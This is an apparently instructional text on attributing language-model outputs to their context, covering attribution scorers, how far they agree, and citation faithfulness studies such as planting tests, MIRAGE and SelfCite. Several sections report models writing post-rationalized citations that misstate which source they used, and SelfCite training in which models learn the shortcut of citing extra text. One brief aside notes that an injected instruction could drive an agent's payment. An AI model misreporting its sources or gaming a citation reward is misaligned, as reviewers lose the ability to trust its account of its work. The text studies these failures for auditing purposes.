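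The reviewer could instead have the agent redo its reasoning without the records, which measures their total effect on whether it proposes the payment. That takes many runs, and Jiang and colleagues point out that each rerun can also change the text that later steps depend on.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much of an answer's attribution can go to the model's written reasoning instead of the input. They had Qwen3 8B find several items scattered through a long text, and used AttnLRP to attribute its final answers. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The top tenth of the input ranking contained 26% of the key input tokens when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The exact figures may not carry over to removal scorers, because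 AttnLRP agreed poorly with leave-one-out in earlier tests.

A source's appearance in the reasoning doesn't prove that the source affected the answer, either. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. It typically jumped at one point, often in a single step, and later steps left it unchanged. If the agent mentions the ledger only after that jump, the mention probably had no effect on the payment. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens help the model compute its answer, but that their English text need not accurately describe that computation.

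### Tracing influence through the reasoning

Attribution graphs try to recover the influence that passes through intermediate text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced a method called CAGE that builds such a graph on top of any ordinary scorer:

1. For each sentence the model wrote, score everything before it, including the model's own earlier sentences.
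2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that they become shares adding up to 1.
3. Follow every path from the output back to the prompt, multiply the shares along each path, and add up the results for each source.

Take a simpler payment case with one invoice record, a user's request and one sentence of reasoning. These shares are invented:

| | From the request | From the invoice | From the reasoning |
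|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.10 | 0.90 | – |
| Payment | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Looking only at direct influence on the payment, the request ranks above the invoice. But the invoice also shaped the reasoning, so its total is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.73, and the request's is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.27. In matrix form, with A for the table of shares, the total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

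where each power of A covers paths with one more step.

Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five scorers and four small models. On school mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they counted how many relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and 134% at most. Methods that spread credit evenly score better on this measure. The padding was also just the words "Unrelated sentence.", which are easier to dismiss than a plausible but irrelevant invoice.

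Another test deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked how quickly the output became less likely. CAGE beat the ordinary version of every scorer in all 120 comparisons, across three datasets. The average gains were smaller, between 11% and 16%, but their consistency is good evidence that tracing through the reasoning helps.

The graph is still a simplification, as Walker and Ewetz acknowledge. It assumes that influence can be multiplied along a path, although a source may affect a part of the reasoning that the answer never uses. Turning scores into shares also discards their size. If the sources all duplicate one another, so that removing any one of them barely changes a sentence, the shares still add up to 1 and tiny effects look large. A reviewer should keep the original scores next to the graph and run the joint removals on any sources that might overlap.

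CAGE scores whole sentences and takes a lot of computation for long reasoning. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, scores tokens and handles a whole span of output in one pass. It first scores the reasoning by its influence on the answer, then uses those scores as weights to trace the important parts back to the input. Pan and colleagues report that it is more than 130 times faster than existing methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, argues that FlashTrace can still give the original evidence too little credit because it follows only a limited number of steps. The method proposed in that paper adds up all the paths.

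### Support and opposition within one source

Step 2 of CAGE also removes evidence that a source made the output less likely. The step has a practical purpose, because without it the values grew out of control and changed sign along the paths. But an approver may need that evidence. Suppose the supplier's email contains the sentences "Please pay the March invoice this week" and "Hold the payment if the delivery is incomplete." The first might raise the log-probability of the payment by 0.85 and the second lower it by 0.80, leaving the email with a score of 0.05. Scoring the sentences separately would show the effect of the warning.

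*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a scorer that keeps the signs. It runs the model on the original input and again with all the scored tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens, while holding the response fixed. It then divides the change in log-probability among the tokens by working backward through the network. It uses the average slope between the two runs rather than the gradient at one point, so it can still detect a large effect when the curve is flat at the original input. The scores add up to the measured change, and a reader can sum them over a sentence or a document.

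DeltaTrace scores the reasoning and the answer together, which avoids the problem of reasoning that hides the source. In a deletion test like Walker and Ewetz's, it did best of seven scorers on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the area under the probability curve (lower is better) was 0.070, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace and 0.249 for removing text directly. But when two quantities change together inside the network, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally, so possible duplicates still need to be tested as a pair.

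### Inputs unlike ordinary text

Removing a source can also change the output for reasons unrelated to its content. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that the length of models' reasoning on the same mathematics problems changed significantly when irrelevant text surrounded the problems. In the cases the researchers inspected, the model briefly noted that the extra text was irrelevant and moved on, with no sign that the text's meaning had influenced the solution. A source might therefore get a high score because removing it shortened the context or left a gap where the model expected text.

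Some scorers fill the gap left by a removed sentence with natural text. In Walker and Ewetz's experiments, the plain method replaced a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, while ReAGent had another language model write replacement words. Before CAGE was applied, ReAGent covered slightly more of the relevant sentences in the mathematics problems (for example, 25% instead of 23% for Qwen3 8B). On the deletion tests, the two methods were close and neither was consistently ahead. But those tests also replaced sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, so they may have favored the plain method.

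Natural replacements can restore the information that was meant to be removed. For example, a model that fills in the missing invoice record after reading the ledger copy might write the same account number back in. Anyone using replacements should read a few of them to check for this.

A simple control is to replace the source with neutral text of the same length. In the invoice case, the reviewer could replace the supplier's email with, say, an email about office hours. If the probability of the payment again falls from 0.80 to about 0.76, the supplier's email's score of 0.05 probably reflects the disturbance and not its content. If the probability stays at 0.80, the supplier's email may still have influenced the payment, because some of its sentences may raise the probability while others lower it.

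## Deciding what to do when scorers disagree

Two scorers run on the same output often produce different rankings. In the invoice case, leave-one-out put the user's request first and the email second. Suppose a text-similarity scorer puts the two records at the top instead:

| Rank | Leave-one-out | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's request | Invoice record |
| 2 | Email | Ledger copy |
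| 3 | Invoice record | User's request |
| 4 | Ledger copy | Email |

(The two records tie under leave-one-out, so their order in that column is arbitrary.)

### Measuring agreement

Top-k overlap is the share of the top k sources that two rankings have in common:

top-k overlap = (number of sources in both top-k lists) / k

Here the top-k overlap is 0 for k = 2 and 0.67 for k = 3. The 0.67 is below chance, because the top k of two random rankings of n sources overlap by k/n on average, which is 0.75 for the top three of four. For the top three of 98 sentences, chance gives 0.03, so an overlap of 0.67 would be far above it.

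Rank correlation compares the complete rankings. Each source's two ranks in the table differ by two places, so the squared differences add up to 16, and the formula used for the LDS gives 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, is based on pairs of sources. The two rankings agree on the order of two of the six pairs and disagree on four, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the list. With A_d for the overlap of the top d sources,

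RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

where p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. In the example, A₁ to A₄ are 0, 0, 0.67 and 1. With p = 0.5, and with full overlap assumed beyond the fourth place, RBO is 0.21.

Whether two scorers seem to agree can depend on the measure. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two sources in the leave-one-out ranking gives a new ranking that has a correlation of 0.8 with the old one. RBO, however, is 0.50 for the top swap and 0.96 for the bottom swap. An approver who reads only the first line or two should prefer RBO or top-k overlap with a small k.

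*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses rank correlations and rank-biased overlap (RBO) to compare methods that trace outputs to training data. It also tests whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, since methods with quite different overall rankings may still agree on many individual comparisons.

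### The disagreement problem

Practitioners knew that scorers could conflict well before context attribution had a name. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs. One described a loan denial where one method counted a bankruptcy as a factor for the denial and another counted it as a factor against. All but one thought that the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared.

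The researchers then measured how often six methods conflicted. They compared each method's 11 highest-scored words, about a quarter of a typical text, on news articles classified by a recurrent network. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words held the same position in both lists. This is a strict measure, but rank correlations were also modest. LIME, which fits a linear model to the results of random removals, had correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods, and Kernel SHAP had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4.

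Agreement was higher on a table of criminal defendants with only seven features, but some of that agreement was guaranteed. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features, and any two lists of five chosen from the same seven must share at least three.

The size of the scored units also mattered. When LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large patches of a photograph, they had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

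In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They often declined to choose, but they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. They could not have told from the explanations alone which one was right, since both were just lists of scores.

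Figures for language models vary as widely. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of combining attention weights across heads and layers, using r², the square of the ordinary correlation. Averaging the weights and taking their maximum gave similar scores (r² between 0.67 and 0.96, depending on the model), but attention rollout had an r² of at most 0.054 with either. A reviewer therefore learns very little about a score from being told only that it comes from attention.

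### A scorer that beat its own training data

Human annotators can also help judge between rankings if the question is which text supports an answer. *Jevidence*, from November 2026, describes a scorer of the same name that matched annotators' choices better than the leave-one-out scores it had learned from.

The scorer works with language models that pick one of several fixed answers without writing any text. To train it, the researchers took 44,747 questions with documents, removed each sentence or table row in turn, and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of attention weights, to predict those falls. The probe resembles AT2, but it uses the average attention from several tokens just before the last token of the prompt as well as the attention from the last token itself. Switching to the earlier tokens made the largest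 difference, raising the share of questions where the probe's first choice was correct from 63% to 84% on average across eight models. Once trained, the probe needs no removals and adds only 2% to 7% to the time the model takes to answer.

The test covered 3,279 questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as contracts, company accounts and clinical trials. Annotators had marked the evidence for each answer. The table shows how often each scorer's top-ranked passage was one the annotators had marked. Jeff-1.1-Large is a version of Gemma-4-31B trained to pick answers.

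| Scorer | Jeff-1.1-Large | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 90.3% | 88.9% | 77.9% |
| ContextCite (128 removals) | 86.4% | 79.2% | 81.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4% | 62.9% | 73.2% |
| AT2 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 45.3% |
| BM25, matched to the question | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Random order | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

Jevidence did better than leave-one-out on 20 of 24 models, but its results can be sensitive to the settings. For another Qwen model, its hit rate on questions about company accounts was 69% when it used eight earlier tokens and 94% when it used seven.

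To find out how the probe could beat its own training data, the researchers also removed all the marked passages together. The two scorers were close on questions where removing a single marked passage lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05, with Jevidence ahead by 1.2 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 on Gemma. In the other questions, the marked passages duplicated one another, unmarked text held the same evidence, or the model did not need the document. Jevidence led on these by 20 to 30 points for Jeff-1.1-Large and 34 to 42 for Gemma.

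How much of this lead concerns support and how much concerns cause depends on the question. If removing all the marked passages lowers the answer's probability but removing one does not, the passages influenced the answer jointly, and ranking one of them first is reasonable whether the score is meant to measure support or cause. But if the model would have given the same answer without the document, a near-zero leave-one-out score is correct about cause, while Jevidence is still credited with a hit for identifying the passage that supports the answer. The researchers say they want evidence relevant to the question, whatever the model relied on.

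The difference is clearer when the model answers wrongly. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, Jevidence's first choice was a marked passage for 90% of the questions the model got right and 85% of those it got wrong. This is very useful to a reviewer who wants to correct a wrong answer, but an investigator may learn little from it about what misled the model, because the passage that supports the right answer may not be the one that led to the wrong answer. For the same reason, a method that is good at finding evidence could rank an injected instruction low even if that instruction determined the output.

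The researchers also asked models whether a proposed figure from a company's accounts was correct, then replaced the figure with a wrong number or the letter "x". Jevidence found the marked rows about as often as before, while leave-one-out found them much less often. Jevidence's stability is useful for checking the accounts, because the checker needs the same rows whatever figure is proposed. But leave-one-out's drop may reflect a real change in which rows caused the answer, since a model might need a particular row to confirm the correct figure but be able to reject "x" without reading any.

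### Scoring one model to explain another

Sometimes the scorer is the same but the models differ. If a provider does not return probabilities, a reviewer may run leave-one-out on an open model and use the scores to explain the closed one. Smaller models worked well as stand-ins in tests by Liu and colleagues, where a large Llama's scores correlated at 0.94 and 0.88 with those of two smaller versions.

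In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues found much weaker agreement between models. They gave 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how the log-odds of "true" against "false" changed. The median r² between these changes across all pairs of models was 0.451, with a range of 0.031 to 0.826. When they removed single words instead, the median was 0.168. They call the stand-in a surrogate, which differs from ContextCite's linear surrogate.

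Part of the gap arises because Liu and colleagues report r, while the other group reports r². Converted to r, the other group's 0.451 and 0.168 become 0.67 and 0.41, still far below Liu and colleagues' 0.94 and 0.88.

Differences between model families don't explain the disagreement. Chlenski and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama that Liu and colleagues had used, and its median r² with three larger Llama models was 0.450, almost the same as the median for all pairs. Random variation doesn't explain the disagreement either. The researchers reran every model five times and found that even the noisiest pair could in principle have reached an r² of 0.913. The open models gave identical results every time, yet agreement among them also fell, from 0.399 to 0.165, when the researchers removed words instead of sentences.

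The most likely explanation is that the questions called for different kinds of answers. Liu and colleagues' HotpotQA questions often have a name or a date as the answer. Removing the sentence that contains it makes the answer far less likely for almost any model, and a few such large effects can produce a high correlation. When the answer is "true" or "false", both options are plausible without the passage, and a model may reach either from several sentences together or from the absence of a statement. Neither group tested this explanation directly, but Chlenski and colleagues' comparison of Qwen 2.5-14B with GPT-4o supports it. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on one sentence. In the top third, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question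 matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time in the top third, so some of the agreement there was easy to achieve.

A reviewer can use this to check a stand-in, because it requires only the stand-in's own scores. The stand-in's confidence can't replace this check, because across six closed or hosted models, Qwen picked the same top sentence slightly less often when confident (57%) than when not (61%).

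Stand-ins are least reliable for explaining mistakes. Among the questions where Qwen's answer depended most on one sentence, when another model had answered wrongly, Qwen matched it 66% to 80% of the time if Qwen made the same mistake, but only 40% to 49% of the time if Qwen answered correctly. An investigator should first check whether the stand-in would also have produced the bad output. Liu and colleagues' method skips this check, since it uses the small model only to estimate how likely the large model's answer is.

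Chlenski and colleagues could measure agreement with GPT-4o because its provider returns some probabilities. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which return none, so a reviewer would need another test for those models. The reviewer could remove the source that the stand-in ranks first, then run the closed model several times to see whether its answer changes. The reviewer should do this soon after the incident, because the provider may change the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five reruns, but their correlation with results from about two months earlier was only 0.925.

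### Finding the reason for a conflict

The easiest check is whether both scorers measure the same thing. In the table at the start of this section they do not, since one measures the effect of removal and the other measures shared wording, so both rankings can be correct.

If both scorers measure the effects of removal, duplicates are a likely cause of the disagreement. Removing the suspected copies together shows whether they are, as it did for the two bank records.

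Some conflicts are only noise, which a reviewer can detect by running each scorer again, with new random removals if it uses them. Two runs of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.953 between their leave-one-out scores but only 0.869 between their rankings, because the many scores near zero changed order between runs. A conflict about which of two sources ranks eighth is rarely worth investigating. Even in the invoice case, the email's lead over the records is only 0.025, which is small compared with the request's score of 3.69.

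If the scorers still disagree after these checks, at least one of them may be unfaithful. The most informative experiment is to remove text for which the two scorers predict different effects. Suppose a gradient scorer ranks the email first by a wide margin and ContextCite scores it near zero. If removing the email lowers the probability of the payment only from 0.80 to 0.76, the gradient scorer has overstated the email's effect in this context. It may still do well on other outputs, and similar errors on several of them would be a better reason to stop using it.

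### Why a majority can be wrong

Accepting the ranking that most scorers agree on improves accuracy when the scorers make independent mistakes and each is right more than half the time. If each of three scorers is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they all fail on the same outputs, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. On a type of case where each is right only 30% of the time, the majority of three independent scorers is right only 22% of the time.

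Scorers often make the same mistakes because they use the same method. In the invoice case, a reviewer might run exact leave-one-out, AttriBoT, the sketching algorithm, ContextCite and Shapley values. AttriBoT and sketching both approximate leave-one-out, so if both are accurate, the email beats the bank records by three votes to two. That result depends on how many versions of leave-one-out the reviewer included. Krishna and colleagues saw similar clusters among gradient methods. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different clusters disagreed strongly.

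Choosing the scorer with the best test results can have the same bias, because removal tests favor scorers that work by removal.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a network so that different explanation methods give similar results on it, with a setting for how much agreement to aim for. In such a network, agreement between those methods is partly a result of the training, so it is weaker evidence that they are faithful.

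Chlenski and colleagues' results for attention show that scorers can agree closely and still predict poorly. Average attention to each sentence was very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but it barely predicted how removing a sentence would change another model's log-odds, with a median r² of 0.002. Attention has no sign, so it could not have predicted whether a sentence pushed toward "true" or "false". When the researchers looked only at the size of the effect, the median r² rose to about 0.20, partly because the question itself received the most attention and had the largest effect. For sentences in the passage alone, it was 0.14.

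## Checking the citations a model writes for itself

Most people who review a model's answers see citations, the numbers or links that follow its sentences, but never attribution scores. Like a score, a citation connects a statement to a source, but it is only text that the model wrote or other software added. It may be unrelated to how the model arrived at the statement.

### Where citations come from

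Some systems have the model answer first and then search for a document to attach to each statement. Others show the model documents before it answers but still add the citations through a separate search afterward. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such citations cannot reflect how the model produced its answer, because the search starts after the answer is written. A model can also write citations as part of its answer, because it was prompted or trained to. These citations may show what the model used, but they are not guaranteed to.

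Prompting alone did not reliably get small models from 2023 to cite their sources. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA 2 7B Chat left 62% of its sentences without a citation and Zephyr 7B left 55%.

Deep research systems search the web and write long reports using agents that pass notes to one another, so the agent that writes the report may cite pages it has seen only in another agent's summary. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each agent's sentences against that agent's own inputs. In Nvidia's AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its inputs did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a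 citation that the notes had included. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it excerpts from the pages instead of notes raised the share of properly cited claims by about 5 percentage points.

### How graders score citations

Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they follow. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A person, a large language model or an entailment model can judge whether a source supports a statement. An entailment model is a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

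*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade research reports by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported the specific claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. More searching lowered this rate. GPT-5.4's fell from 79% when it could make two tool calls to 17% when it could make 150. The grader counted uncertain cases as failures, so a claim that failed wasn't necessarily false.

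Another grading framework, FACT, gave much higher figures: 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The systems differed, so part of the gap may be real, but the choice of grader also matters. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic graders with human judgments using AUROC, the probability that a grader scores a supported statement above an unsupported one (0.5 is guessing). One entailment model was the best on short factual claims, at 0.90, but fell to 0.53 on a set of long answers. On those answers, BERTScore, which compares the two texts' word embeddings, reached 0.91. A prompted language model had no such drop, but it cost about 100 times as much and did not always give the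 same verdict. A reviewer should therefore test a grader on a sample of the documents it will judge.

Some benchmarks instead compare a model's citations with passages that annotators marked in advance, which penalizes a model for citing an unmarked copy of the same fact. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for these copies, 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 systems reversed, and one fine-tuned Qwen model rose from 20th place to 4th. *CiteEval* (2025) leaves out statements that only repeat the user's question or come only from the model's own knowledge, since no retrieved source is the right one to cite for them.

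### Correct citations and faithful citations

These graders measure citation correctness, which is whether the source supports the statement. Citation faithfulness is whether the model used the source to produce the statement. Wallat and colleagues' formal definition of a faithful citation requires both, but the two can come apart in either direction. They use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with two documents in the context. Document 1 contains "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 contains "Berlin has the best night-life". The model answers "Berlin" in all four of these cases:

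| | The model used the cited document | The model did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **The document supports the answer** | The model reads the answer in document 1 and cites document 1. | The model already knows the answer and cites document 1 because it agrees. |
| **The document does not support the answer** | The model does not know the answer, guesses it from document 2 and cites document 2. | The model already knows the answer and cites document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin". |

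The right-hand column shows post-rationalization, where the model attaches a citation to an answer it reached without the source. A reader can tell the two rows apart by opening the cited document, but not the two columns, because the answer and the citation are identical in both columns.

### Wallat and colleagues' planting test

If a model looks for matching words after it has settled on an answer, moving those words should move the citation. Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each one, the model received five passages of about 100 tokens. Cohere's prompt has the model choose which passages to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write it with them.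 The test had four steps:

1. Have the model answer the question with citations.
2. Copy a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, and append it to a different passage.
3. Have the model answer again with the altered passage in its context.
4. Check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The phrase might be just "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage about something else. Those words state no fact there, so the researchers took a citation to that passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

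The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage was chosen at random, in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it.

The figure of "up to 57%" unfaithful citations is the last of these. It is the share of altered passages of one kind that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It covers only the 63% to 70% of runs in which the original phrase appeared again in the new answer. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so a case could count toward the figure even if the model kept its original citation and added the altered passage.

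### The controlled reproduction of September 2026

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence and planted four consecutive words from the model's answer. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

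They also added a control, which runs the same context without the planted words:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

For a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the second share is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and the software always picked the most probable token, so the model repeats its original answer. For a passage borrowed from another question, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control and found a share of 0.2%.

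The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited such a passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the words planted, and 100% of the time without them. The rate without them was 100% because the test had selected passages that the answer already cited, so the high rate with them is not by itself evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers checked only the sentence from which they had taken the words, the effect of planting them was 11 to 20 percentage points.

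Their main measure uses relevant but uncited passages. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage for the original Qwen model and for three search agents that other developers had trained from it:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
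| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which fits two of the three datasets. Across all three, 145 of the original model's 1,123 citations were unfaithful, or about one in eight. The rate was much lower on web pages, so no single figure should be quoted as a property of the model.

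The agents' developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding final answers that matched a reference answer. This training did not make citations more faithful. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no significant difference from the original model on any dataset. R-Search had a higher rate on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, at 3 points. The samples were large enough that the researchers would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. This is unsurprising, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage receives the full reward.

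The comparison has limits. The developers had trained the agents to run their own searches, but Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages. They also had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other fine-tuning.

### Why one study found 57% and the other 14%

Some of the difference arises because the two studies counted different cases. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case, including those in which the planted words did not reappear. Wallat and colleagues left those cases out. If they had included them, and Command R+ had never cited the altered passage in them, their figure would have been between 36% and 40% instead of 57%. The new control does not explain the difference, because its value is zero for the kind of passage that both figures are based on.

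The remaining gap is large and could come from the models, the prompts or the choice of words to plant. For passages from unrelated questions, the rates on Natural Questions were almost the same in the two studies, at 12% and 10.8%, so Command R+ was not simply more attracted to matching words. The studies differed when the altered passage was on topic. A model that can cite several passages may add one that looks relevant and contains the right phrase, while a model restricted to one citation would have to drop its original source. This may explain much of the gap, but neither study tested it.

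Both figures also depend on how one interprets the test. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites that passage could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it explains the citations. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies citation faithfulness with facts from after the models' training cutoff, so the models are unlikely to have already known the answers.

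Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing can depend on shallow matches. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. It then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. That activation seemed to carry a signal that the document mentioned the same country. The activation at the answer was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer, but they studied one small model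 with one document at a time and did not trace how it produced its answers.

### MIRAGE: citations from the model's internals

Instead of relying on the model to report its sources, Qi and colleagues derive citations from its computations. Their method, MIRAGE, first looks for the words in the answer that depended on the context. For each token, it compares the model's probabilities with and without the retrieved documents, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

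m = Σ p(t | with documents) × log [ p(t | with documents) / p(t | without documents) ]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t. Suppose the model chooses between only two tokens. If the documents raise the probability of one from 0.10 to 0.90, m is 1.76. If they raise it from 0.94 to 0.95, m is about 0.001. MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose m exceeds a threshold.

For each of those tokens, it finds the token the model would have preferred without the documents. It then uses the contrastive gradient norm to score how strongly each token in the documents affects the choice between the two. It cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top 5%.

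On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after calibration on 142 annotated examples. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters, given machine translations, agreed 84.2% of the time. On longer English answers from Zephyr, the model's own citations had an F1 score of 30.6, and MIRAGE's had 45.6. For LLaMA 2, MIRAGE raised the score only from 26.0 to 27.6, because recall rose but precision fell.

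Neither test directly measures faithfulness. The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, and an entailment model graded the longer answers. Qi and colleagues give an example where support and use may differ. A model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, and cited a document that explained how to silence an alarm after it went off. The entailment model accepted the citation, while MIRAGE found no source for the claim. MIRAGE was probably right, but the F1 score would count its result as a mistake.

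MIRAGE needs access to the model's weights, and its gradients can miss a source when the model already gives its chosen token a probability close to 1. The version without calibration sets its threshold relative to the other tokens in the same answer, so a few tokens will usually pass even if the model wrote the whole answer from knowledge stored in its weights and the documents had very little effect on it.

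### SelfCite: training a model with removal tests

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train the model to write better citations. Their reward combines a necessity test with a sufficiency test. With r for a statement, C for the context and E for the sentences that the statement cites,

reward = [log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)] + [log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)]

= log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

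A list of citations gets a high reward if the cited sentences alone make the statement likely and the rest of the context does not. For each statement, the software samples ten lists and keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers then train the model on 2,000 examples to prefer the chosen lists to its original ones.

The starting model, LongCite-8B, had already been trained to cite. Selecting the best list of citations raised its average F1 score on five sets of long documents from 73.8 to 77.5. Further training without selection raised the score to 77.9, and combining training with selection raised it to 79.1. ContextCite, applied to a related Llama model with 256 removals per statement, scored 68.9.

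The chosen lists tended to be a little longer than the rejected ones, so the model learned the shortcut of citing more text, and its F1 score on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The researchers corrected this by padding the rejected lists with random nearby sentences, and the score rose to 71.5.

GPT-4o graded these citations for support, so the scores do not show that they became more faithful. The reward does depend on the model's own probabilities, but it inherits the limits of removal. The invoice case shows how. Suppose the user's request always stays in place and the payment has a probability of 0.74 with only the invoice record:

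| Cited source | Probability with only the cited source | Probability with everything else | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bank records | 0.76 | 0.04 | 2.94 |
| Invoice record | 0.74 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| Email | 0.04 | 0.76 | −2.94 |

The sufficiency test helps here because it scores the invoice record well above the email, which leave-one-out does not. But the reward strongly favors citing both the invoice record and its copy, so an agent that read only the invoice record would get a lower reward for honestly citing it alone than for adding the copy it never read.

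Knowledge stored in the model's weights causes a more basic problem. If the model would make a statement with a probability of about 0.90 whatever the context contains, every possible citation earns a reward close to zero. The reward then gives almost no guidance in the cases where post-rationalization is most likely.

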